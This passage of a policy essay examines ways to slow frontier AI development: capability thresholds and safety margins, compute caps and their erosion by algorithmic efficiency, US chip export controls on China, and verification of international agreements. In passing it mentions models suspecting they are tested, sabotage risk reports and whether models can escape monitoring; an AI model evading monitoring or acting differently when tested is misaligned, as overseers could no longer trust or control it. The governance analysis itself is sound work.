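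Another remedy is a safety margin, which would require regulators to act well before AI reaches a dangerous level. For example, suppose they thought that a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, would be dangerous. With reviews every six months and today's doubling time, they would have to act at about 50 hours, which a company now at 27 hours would reach in a little over three months. The margin would fail if automated research then doubled the pace of progress, because the time horizon would grow 10-fold before the next review. Regulators would need the widest margin during an acceleration, but they would not yet know how wide to make it.

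Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold margin of this kind. The company dropped it in 2024 after finding that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin and that it had no way to predict one confidently. Margins also cause false alarms, and a company that has to slow down for a danger that never comes will resist the next warning.

A third approach is to monitor the research itself instead of testing the model, using indicators such as the share of research that AI leads. Because these indicators describe real projects, they saturate less quickly than tests, and a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. But staff who rate their own projects can bias the results, and outside reviewers found gaps in the companies' internal monitoring in 2026. Such indicators also did not settle how near the threshold was in August, when Anthropic's experts and METR's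 disagreed after reviewing much the same private evidence.

How a company carries out its research is harder to dispute than how fast that research is progressing. An inspector can check the company's records to see whether anyone reviewed the design of a training run. A rule could therefore take effect when people stop doing a step like this, well before research is fully automated. The inspector would also need to sample the reviews and question the people who signed them, to catch reviewers who approve everything.

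Governments could also change what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it could no longer confidently rule out that a model had crossed its old threshold. It promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage with every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold. A law could likewise treat developers as above a threshold unless they can show they are below it. Almost every new frontier model would then count as above the threshold, so the consequence would have to be one companies could tolerate each time, such as closer inspection or a cap on how many agents do research. Governments would reserve a full stop for stronger evidence.

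## Can limits on computing power hold?

A regulator can count the chips used to train a model without knowing what the model can do. Because tests of ability can come too late or miss the danger, many plans for slowing AI would track or limit compute instead. But as methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so any fixed limit weakens over time.

### Why compute became the favoured lever

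The founding statement of this approach dates from February 2024. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. But anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a finished model at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and four properties make them easier to govern:

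- They are detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- They are excludable. A government can keep chips from a buyer, but it can hardly keep a published algorithm from a reader.
- They are quantifiable. Officials can measure computing power, and companies can report it in standard units.
- A handful of firms control the supply. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips.

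Governments could use these properties to see who is building what, steer chips towards uses they favour, and enforce bans. The paper's 19 co-authors disagreed about which of these policies, if any, they wanted.

Large data centres have since proved easy to find. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of a site in Inner Mongolia and could see where new buildings had replaced villages. It is harder to measure how much computing goes on inside. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too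 high. Compute is therefore easy to count only with access to a developer's records.

Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison has a serious flaw because the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls every year, whereas a bomb still needs roughly as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago.

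### From reporting rules to export controls

The mildest tool is a reporting threshold, like those in California, New York and the EU. The company doing the training, at the end of the supply chain, must report, and officials mostly have to trust its calculations. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could report large training runs too. To hide a run, a developer and its provider would then both have to misreport it. A developer could still avoid reporting by staying just under the threshold, dividing the work among several providers, or starting from a model that someone else had trained.

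A licence goes further by making the developer wait for a regulator's permission before starting a large run. Representative Khanna's proposed bill would work this way. A company might respond by training abroad or in instalments. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic already keep training the same base models for long periods. If so, it is hard to say which stretch of training needs the licence. A regulator could solve this by counting all the compute ever used to train a model.

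A cap bars everyone from using more than a certain amount of compute, whatever safeguards they offer. MIRI's draft treaty would set one at 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors at data centres could enforce a cap, or chipmakers could build it into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips with physical limits on how they connect to one another, which would make it slow to train one model on a very large number of them. They also discuss "multiparty control", in which a risky run could start only if several parties agreed. Developers would probably respond to the hardware limits with training methods that need less communication between chips. Governments would also have to require restricted chips years in advance, since companies would keep using the unrestricted ones they already own.

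Regulators could instead limit the compute that a company uses for research, including the compute that runs its experiments and the AI systems that do research. They would have to work inside the company's data centres, with access to records of what each group of chips is doing. A company could evade the limit by mislabelling its work, for instance by recording experiments as work for customers or running them through a subsidiary.

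The tools described so far apply once a developer has the chips, while location checks help governments follow chips from the factory to a data centre. One method is to send a signal to a chip and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. A smuggler could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but not closer. The smuggler could also unplug it, although a chip that stopped answering would attract attention. The check cannot show who is using the chip remotely, so data centre operators would also have to identify their customers.

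Export controls are the strongest tool in use because they affect whether a country can get chips at all. The United States restricts what chip designers such as Nvidia may sell and requires factories to check whom they are making advanced chips for. Controls on chip-making machines apply furthest back in the supply chain. They have little effect on how many chips a country has today, but without those machines it will struggle to make its own later. Buyers can get around export controls by smuggling chips, renting them in another country or building a domestic industry. Building an industry takes longest but is the hardest to reverse.

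### How fast a cap loosens

Kaplan's post, published on 4 December 2026, gave the clearest evidence yet that caps on training compute are a weak defence. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. backslashN notes that an Anthropic employee later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

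The heaviest American duties begin at 10^26 FLOP. A model below that threshold is not a "frontier model" under California's or New York's law, so the duties attached to each new frontier model may not apply to it. The laws would still cover Anthropic as a company if it has trained one model above the threshold. Nesov thinks it has, and that Kaplan's "most" does not include its largest models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that better software cuts compute requirements about sixfold a year. Models from different years have rarely taken the same tests, so the researchers first put many benchmarks on a single scale. They then combined this scale with data on training compute to estimate statistically how much of the models' improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

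At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to do the training, if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites. US export rules let a foreign data centre devote up to about 750 to Chinese companies without a licence. A large AI company might have 100,000 or more.

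| | Compute needed | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 750 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | 495 years | 10.6 years | 29 days |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 83 years | 21 months | 5 days |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 14 years | 3.5 months | 19 hours |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.3 years | 18 days | 3 hours |

These figures ignore practical obstacles, such as a small cluster having too little memory, but they also ignore improvements in chips. In two years, a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore allow developers to train a model that would take 36 times as much compute with today's methods.

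A cap could still slow progress, though it would not come close to pausing it. Suppose companies would otherwise have quadrupled the compute in their largest runs each year. With efficiency also improving sixfold a year, the effective size of those runs would grow 24-fold a year without a cap and sixfold with one, which is a large difference after several years.

Governments could try to hold capability constant by lowering the cap sixfold every year. A cap that began at 10^26 FLOP would reach 10^22 in about five years, and would then apply to anyone who ran 16 H100s for 18 days. That conflicts with one of the main safeguards Sastry and colleagues recommend, leaving small-scale computing alone. They recommend it because monitoring can threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and each of those dangers grows with the number of people monitored. Even a very low cap would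 also miss specialised models that use little compute but have a dangerous skill, for instance in biology.

The sixfold estimate could be too low or too high. If automated research doubled the pace of software progress, efficiency would rise 36-fold a year and the cap would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP in about two and a half years. But some methods help only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The sixfold figure comes from years in which training runs were also growing, so part of the gain may have depended on that growth. Developers would lose that part under a cap, and the cap would become less effective more slowly than the table suggests.

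These numbers also matter for Plan A, in which the United States and China would inspect nearly all the world's chips and companies would publish their training methods. The commenter backslashN points out that publishing methods was supposed to be safe because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's creators assumed, a smaller hidden cluster would be enough to use them. Another commenter concludes that Plan A's pause could not last as long.

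Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Claude Fable 5, a large model that Anthropic released in June, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. Training a similar model would still take about 10^26 FLOP, which is beyond any small hidden cluster for now. This is a good reason not to abandon compute limits today, but by the sixfold estimate it will hold for only a year or two.

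### Replacing FLOP with another measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an alternative on 22 November. Before reinforcement learning, a model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its pretraining loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. Researchers also express the loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

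Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross the next limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. If a company finds a way to train the same model on a sixth of the chips, its compute falls but its loss does not change, so the better method could get it round a limit on compute but not one on loss. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called loss "directionally much better than just compute".

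To support the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models that it had trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, and adds that measures of the models' capabilities did not speed up as much. Researchers do not yet agree why.

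Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own losses in return, but does not think loss would work as the only limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, through which models now learn much of what they can do. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create its own safety problems.

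The companies also cannot yet compare their numbers, because OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code and Anthropic uses different data. They would need a shared test text that someone keeps secret. If the text leaked into training data, a model could memorize it and get a better loss without being more capable. This would make the measurements meaningless, though it would not help a company facing a limit.

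Radar Digital reports that Anthropic would instead combine three kinds of evidence: what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI does. Independent evaluators inside the companies would help check this evidence. These measures track the danger much more directly than a FLOP count does, but they bring back the problems of testing. A company and a regulator can argue for months about whether AI "led" a piece of research, but they can use records to settle how many chips ran for how many days.

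Caputo foresaw part of this problem early in 2025. Governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that companies would improve their models through ever larger pretraining runs. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it. Counts of training FLOP do not include that compute. This warning has held up better than the draft's suggestion that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", which OpenAI's losses now make doubtful.

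A FLOP threshold is a poor way to limit how capable AI becomes, but it is still useful for deciding whom to inspect. It takes little effort to apply and exempts almost every university and start-up. A regulator should treat it as a filter, lower it as methods improve, and add another way to cover companies like Anthropic that stay near the frontier with smaller training runs.

### Limits on research compute

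Training caps apply to the largest runs, but automated research uses chips all the time, both for the AI systems doing the research and for the experiments they design. Despite the post's points about efficiency, Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on a company's total research compute might therefore work where a cap on single runs fails.

Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s for research. At the rate in the table, they perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run every 29 days. If every experiment stays below 10^26 FLOP, a cap at that level would not slow this work. Halving the number of chips would slow it immediately, because the company would have to run fewer AI researchers, fewer experiments or both.

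How long a limit on research compute kept working would depend on how large the experiments need to be. If small experiments are enough, better software would let the company do the same research on fewer chips. If efficiency rose sixfold a year here too, the company would make up for losing half its chips in less than five months. Limiting research compute would then work only slightly better than limiting training compute.

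If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as frontier training runs, they would need more computing power as models grew, and a limit on it would hold for much longer than if small experiments were enough. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether experiments have to be that large.

A cap on the size of training runs, without a limit on research compute, might ease a bottleneck that would otherwise have slowed automated research. Frontier models would stop growing, so a company with a fixed number of chips could run more experiments at the largest permitted size as its chips and software improved. Governments that wanted to slow self-improvement would do better to limit research compute, with or without a cap on single runs.

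Enforcing a limit on the computing power used for AI research would require knowing how companies divide their chips among training models, running experiments, running AI researchers and serving customers. Anthropic has started to publish some figures on how it allocates compute, and expects them to change if companies agree to slow down. Voluntary figures are a useful start, but a binding limit would require an outsider with access to the underlying records. Companies also shift chips between uses from hour to hour, so an annual average could hide months of intense research. A limit on each week's average would be harder to get around.

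A limit on total research compute would also give regulators some time to notice and adjust when a new method means one kind of training needs much less compute, because the company still could not do ten times as much of everything overnight with the same chips. With a cap on single runs, the company could use the new method at full scale the same day.

### US controls and the Chinese compute gap

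The largest test of compute controls so far is the American attempt to keep advanced chips from China, which began in October 2022. The policy has been unsteady. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left parts of the law unclear until November 2026.

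By then, Chinese companies were renting large numbers of American chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing a report in the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power available to China through foreign clouds at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, on course to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If Chinese companies could pool 1 million H100s, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three days.

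A new rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, although BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This also covers companies with a parent there.
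- Significant means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has about 16,000, which is where the figure of 750 comes from.
- Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days to get a licence.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips too, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies operating there are mostly exempt.
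- The rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

The threshold is low enough that operators renting out 1 million H100s without licences would have to spread them over more than 1,300 data centres. The rule also counts linked data centres together, so an operator could not avoid it by dividing one large site on paper. The rule can still fail because the licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, which rewards suppliers that don't ask many questions. A Chinese customer might also hide behind a company with its headquarters elsewhere, and the government can grant the licences.

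Past enforcement gives some reason for doubt. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a quarrel with China. If officials relax controls for the sake of trade talks, those controls will slow China less than the written rules suggest.

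Congress may tighten the rules further. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed having the Commerce Department track chips, letting Congress review licences for sales to China, and making allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on chip-making machines. IFP also wants stronger controls on those machines and fewer gaps in chip controls.

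Despite the leaks, the controls have left China with far less computing power for AI. China is short of good chips, not buildings or electricity. Everlyn and colleagues put its data centres at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment. But Cottier and Bye estimate that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

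The gap in chip production is wider still. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by each chip's performance, and conclude that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Huawei plans better chips, larger clusters and better software, but they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls block its most important ways to grow. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home.

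Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from these numbers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best publicly released American models by some months. If China had 25 times less compute and relied on efficiency gains of sixfold a year, it would take nearly two years to match a given American model. Part of the difference is due to rented chips and to distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. IFP wants the government to help American companies prevent distillation. Another reason may be that, if a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP, as Kaplan's disclosure indicates, a Chinese laboratory does not need the world's largest data centre to build one.

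The American lead over China is probably larger than it appears from public models, because American companies have stronger unreleased ones. Even so, chip controls have done much more to limit how much AI China can run than to limit how good its best models are.

### Buying time or racing

The same export controls can serve different purposes. IFP recommends them because a longer American lead would give the United States more time to deal with the risks of automated research, and more leverage over other countries. On this view, a company can delay a dangerous model if no rival is about to build one. The Trump administration mainly wants the lead for its own sake. BIS described its November rule as a way to protect national security while spreading American technology, and did not mention slowing AI down.

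Suppose Chinese companies are eight months behind and better controls increase this to twelve. American companies could then spend four extra months on safety and still be eight months ahead. If they carry on at full speed instead, the controls will have widened their lead without adding any time for safety. The November rule does not require American companies to spend the extra time on safety.

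Controls could matter more once AI does most of the research. Today a Chinese laboratory can partly make up for its lack of chips with talented people. If the researchers are AI systems, a country with one twenty-fifth of the compute can run about one twenty-fifth as many, assuming that its models are equally efficient and that it devotes the same share of its chips to research. The leading country's extra researchers would duplicate some of each other's work, so it would progress less than 25 times as fast. Its lead could still grow from months to years.

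This helps anyone who wants the United States to have time to be careful, but it also gives China a reason to fear falling permanently behind and to steal American models instead of training its own. IFP therefore wants security guidelines to protect model weights from theft. China would not need chips to train a stolen model, but it would still need them to run it.

The controls also weaken some of the influence they depend on. Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling" among the risks of governing compute, and the American controls have given China a strong reason to build a separate supply chain. If China succeeds, the United States and its allies will no longer control the supply of advanced chips and will have much less to offer or withhold in a negotiation. Somala and Bye estimate that this will not happen before 2030, while forecasts of fully automated AI research range from the end of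 2027 to 2032. Chip controls may therefore last through the years when they are most needed, but a government that wants to trade them for limits on automated research may not have that option indefinitely.

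## Would rivals join a slowdown, and could it be checked?

A government trading chip controls for limits on automated research needs a partner that will keep its side of the deal. Within one country, a legislature can turn an agreement between companies into law and fine any company that breaks it, but no court can force the United States or China to keep an agreement. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a post by tomsmilton, quotes Amodei telling the World Economic Forum that it is very hard to get an enforceable agreement in which both countries slow down.

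### The incentive to cheat

Suppose two developers, or two states, are tied for the lead. Each can slow down or race. The numbers below are invented, and measure how much better or worse off each side is than if both slowed down.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −10, B: +10 |
| A races | A: +10, B: −10 | A: −5, B: −5 |

If B slows down, A does better by racing (10 instead of 0). If B races, A still does better by racing (−5 instead of −10). B reasons the same way, so both race and get −5, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can prevent deals that both states want, and argues that an agreement is unlikely to change much if nobody can detect cheating.

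Inspections change the calculation. Let p be the chance that inspectors catch a cheater, G the gain from cheating undetected, and L the loss if caught. A cheater can expect (1 − p)G − pL, while a side that complies gets 0. Compliance therefore pays when:

pL > (1 − p)G, which is the same as p > G / (G + L)

With a prize for cheating of G = 10 and a penalty of L = 5, the chance of being caught, p, must exceed two thirds. If the penalty rose to 20, inspectors would need to catch just over a third of cheaters. If instead the penalty stayed at 5 and the prize rose to 40, perhaps because the winner could dominate everyone else, they would need to catch more than eight in nine. Governments can therefore improve an agreement's chances by inspecting better, punishing harder or shrinking the prize, for instance by promising to share the benefits of advanced AI.

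The formula leaves out both sides' fear of losing control of AI. Suppose each side thinks a race might end with nobody in control, and counts this as an expected loss of 4 whenever anyone races. If inspectors would stop a cheater in time, G falls to 6 and the required p falls to about 55%. If the expected loss is 12, racing against a rival that has slowed down becomes a net loss (10 − 12 = −2). But if the rival races, slowing down would still be worse than racing too (−22 instead of −17). Each side would then prefer to slow down if it were confident that the other would too, and inspections would mainly provide that confidence.

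This makes agreement much easier, but only if both governments share the fear and apply it to their own laboratories. A government that distrusts only its rival's engineers still faces the original temptation.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the required p. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state 10% of the time, complying is worth less, and the required p in the original example rises from 67% to 70%. Timing matters more, because p should be the chance of catching a cheater early enough for a penalty to work. If an intelligence explosion took six months and inspectors needed a year to be sure of a violation, the cheater might be so far ahead by then that no penalty could hurt it.

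*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the United States might not need an agreement as long as chip controls and very strong security around model weights preserved its lead.

### What inspectors would have to establish

The most detailed study of the inspections themselves is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and assumes that developers declare, in confidence, which chips they have and what they do with them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

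1. The declared work is the work the chips really did.
2. That work follows the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden data centres.

A rational cheater would choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 30% of hidden data centres, the cheater would build a hidden data centre, so p, the chance of detection, would be about 30% for the whole agreement. With a prize of 10, the penalty would then have to be more than 23 to deter cheating.

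Three independent methods that each catch a third of violations in the same gap would together catch about 70% of them, which is just enough in the original example. In practice the methods are not fully independent, because a state that can hide a building from satellites may also be good at keeping its builders quiet.

### How the methods work

**Counting chips.** Inspectors would track a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, to check that nobody was secretly stockpiling them. This is much easier for new chips than for the millions already sold. Satellite images and building suppliers' records could help locate data centres, although Baker and colleagues note that a state could build one underground or even under water. Few companies have built underwater data centres, so such a project would add to the number of people who could reveal it.

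Inspectors visiting a data centre could compare the building with its plans, look for hidden rooms, and install tamper-evident cameras, but they could not see what the chips were calculating. Armed forces will also not want foreign inspectors near their computers. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment. They also suggest research into containerised data centres, which a military could have inspected and then move to a secret location.

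A chip could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an answer. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it with Anthropic to pilot confidential safety tests.

The weakness of this method is that a state would have to trust a chip that its rival holds and may have designed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component even though it had a high-level security certificate. Manufacturers can rarely repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

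Measuring devices separate from the chips avoid some of these problems, because both sides can examine a simple device more easily than an advanced chip. A network tap would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and software would check the sample against the declared work. Capturing all the traffic would require new hardware, since some connections are built into the same package as the chips.

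Sensors could also measure electricity use, to see whether the declared work accounts for all of it. The readings would have a margin of error, which a cheater could exploit. If the margin were 5% at a site with 100,000 H100s, 5,000 chips could do undeclared work without being detected. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, those chips would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about six days, and 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months. Sensors this accurate could therefore help enforce a loose limit, but not one as strict as the treaty's.

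Inspectors could rerun random parts of a training run on computers they trust and see whether they get roughly the same result. They would need further tests to catch a developer who faked records of training that never happened.

Power readings can roughly indicate whether chips are training a model or running one, but not whether a running model is doing research or serving customers. To enforce a rule on automated research, inspectors would need software to examine the models' inputs and outputs, including customers' private conversations.

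A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly and report lies. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Both methods work because large projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%.

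Automated research would weaken this protection. If 30 people could run the same project with AI agents, the chance would fall to 26%. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator would then need someone to remove that training, adding at least one possible witness.

**Spying.** States already use intelligence agencies to check on rivals, and this doesn't require the rival's permission. The agencies are good at finding new data centres and power stations, but Harack and colleagues doubt they could reliably follow the computations in a rival's data centres. Evidence from spies is also hard to show other countries without exposing the source.

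The table compares the methods. The last column is partly a matter of judgement.

| Method | Usable now | Still missing | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records, satellite images, site visits | A register, and a way to trace chips already sold | Number and location of chips |
| Data centre inspection | Cameras, methods from nuclear inspections | Permission to enter, rules for military sites | Layout and equipment |
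| On-chip measurement | Confidential computing on some chips, probably breakable | Secure designs, then several years to replace enough chips | Models, code and data, if the protection fails |
| Network taps | Mature networking technology | Analysis software, and new hardware for full coverage | Parts of models and users' data |
| Power sensors | Basic sensors | Accurate models of how much power each kind of work needs | Little beyond how busy the chips are |
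| Rerunning work | Small-scale methods | Tests for faked records, computers both sides trust | Models, code and training data |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost everything | Protection from a hostile state | Whatever the staff know |
| Intelligence | Already in use | A view of what chips are computing | Anything the spies find |

Most methods that would show what the chips are doing need years of work, so for now checks would have to rely on what people say or on outside observation.

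### Building an inspection system

The hardest political problem is that an inspector who can see enough to verify a model may also be able to steal it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which rival states would build and guard together. It would work roughly like this:

1. As a developer's chips work, either the chips or devices in the network produce cryptographic commitments. These are short codes that act like fingerprints of the data without revealing it.
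2. The developer later sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there check that the data match the fingerprints, so the developer cannot substitute a harmless model.
4. They run the inspectors' tests, which the developer cannot see, and release only the results.

In this design, each side keeps its secrets unless someone breaks the security, which highly skilled spies would try to do. Both governments would also have to inspect the equipment in the original data centres, because a fingerprint is worthless if a cheater can route some of the work around the device that makes it.

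In July 2025, Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Some parts could be ready sooner. Devices beside the chips might take only several months of focused work, whereas new features on the chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. The estimate is fairly robust to surprises because they assumed that developers can spread training over many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly.

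If a complete verification system took five years to build, it would be ready at the end of 2031. Forecasts of fully automated AI research start at the end of 2027, so the system might well arrive too late. An early agreement would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews, chip counts and intelligence, with technical checks added as they became ready. Baker and colleagues report very little spending on the problem. They cite one fund that granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on verification devices and another that expected to give $2–10 million in 2025.

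IFP wants the US government to speed this up with a consortium that CAISI would lead together with industry. The consortium would:

- set up test beds, where companies, officials and nonprofits could try out verification hardware
- run prize competitions, with money from philanthropists
- coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre

Under IFP's proposal, two government science funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start their own research programmes, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without anyone's cooperation. IFP also wants American and Chinese officials to work together on guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare verification measures.

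The plan is sensible because most of it would be useful even without a treaty. A company could use the same equipment to prove to its own government, or to a customer, which model it was running. But a data centre that the United States built alone would prove only that the technology worked. China would have no reason to trust it until Chinese engineers had taken some of the devices apart, and the plan would be stronger if they were invited to do so early.

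States would also have to choose who inspects. A neutral body could more easily convince both sides that it was not there to spy. Rival governments could probably start inspecting each other sooner, and they have their own intelligence agencies to help.

### How far the arms-control comparison goes

Anthropic thinks that detecting a violation, let alone verifying compliance, would be much harder for AI than for other technologies, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

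Satellites can find a large data centre, as they found China's in Inner Mongolia, but finding one doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. Missile silos are easier to check because the treaty limits the silos themselves.

The usual example of success is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in each country. Since the treaty banned all such missiles, finding a single one would have proved a violation. A slowdown would permit AI up to some limit, so inspectors would have to measure whether developers had exceeded it.

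Harack and colleagues find the treaty encouraging because new ways of checking missiles came before it and widened the range of deals that politicians could consider. Anthropic, however, says that such systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long". Both points support starting work on checking technology before anyone has agreed to an AI treaty.

The treaty's end is less encouraging. The United States accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. Detection had worked well enough (p was high), but the penalties did not bring Russia back into compliance (L was too low).

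Nuclear energy is a closer comparison to AI than missiles are, because uranium has peaceful uses and inspectors have to show that nobody is diverting it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this by checking states' declarations and looking for undeclared sites, and Baker and colleagues adapted their four goals from its framework. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what each of the agency's methods offers AI governance. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own inspections, so an AI inspectorate would probably depend on intelligence agencies too.

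Inspecting an AI developer carries a greater risk of theft than inspecting a uranium enrichment plant, because a model's weights can fit on a portable drive and whoever has them has the product. On the other hand, computers can check one another's work without showing it to a person, while inspectors at a missile factory have few comparable methods. An article in Lawfare places AI among the harder things states have tried to verify, but still describes verification as possible.

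### The diplomacy of 2026

The United States and China are the two governments whose agreement matters most. Their last official dialogue on AI was in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and Xi agreed to begin a new one when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two countries can cooperate in practical ways while they compete.

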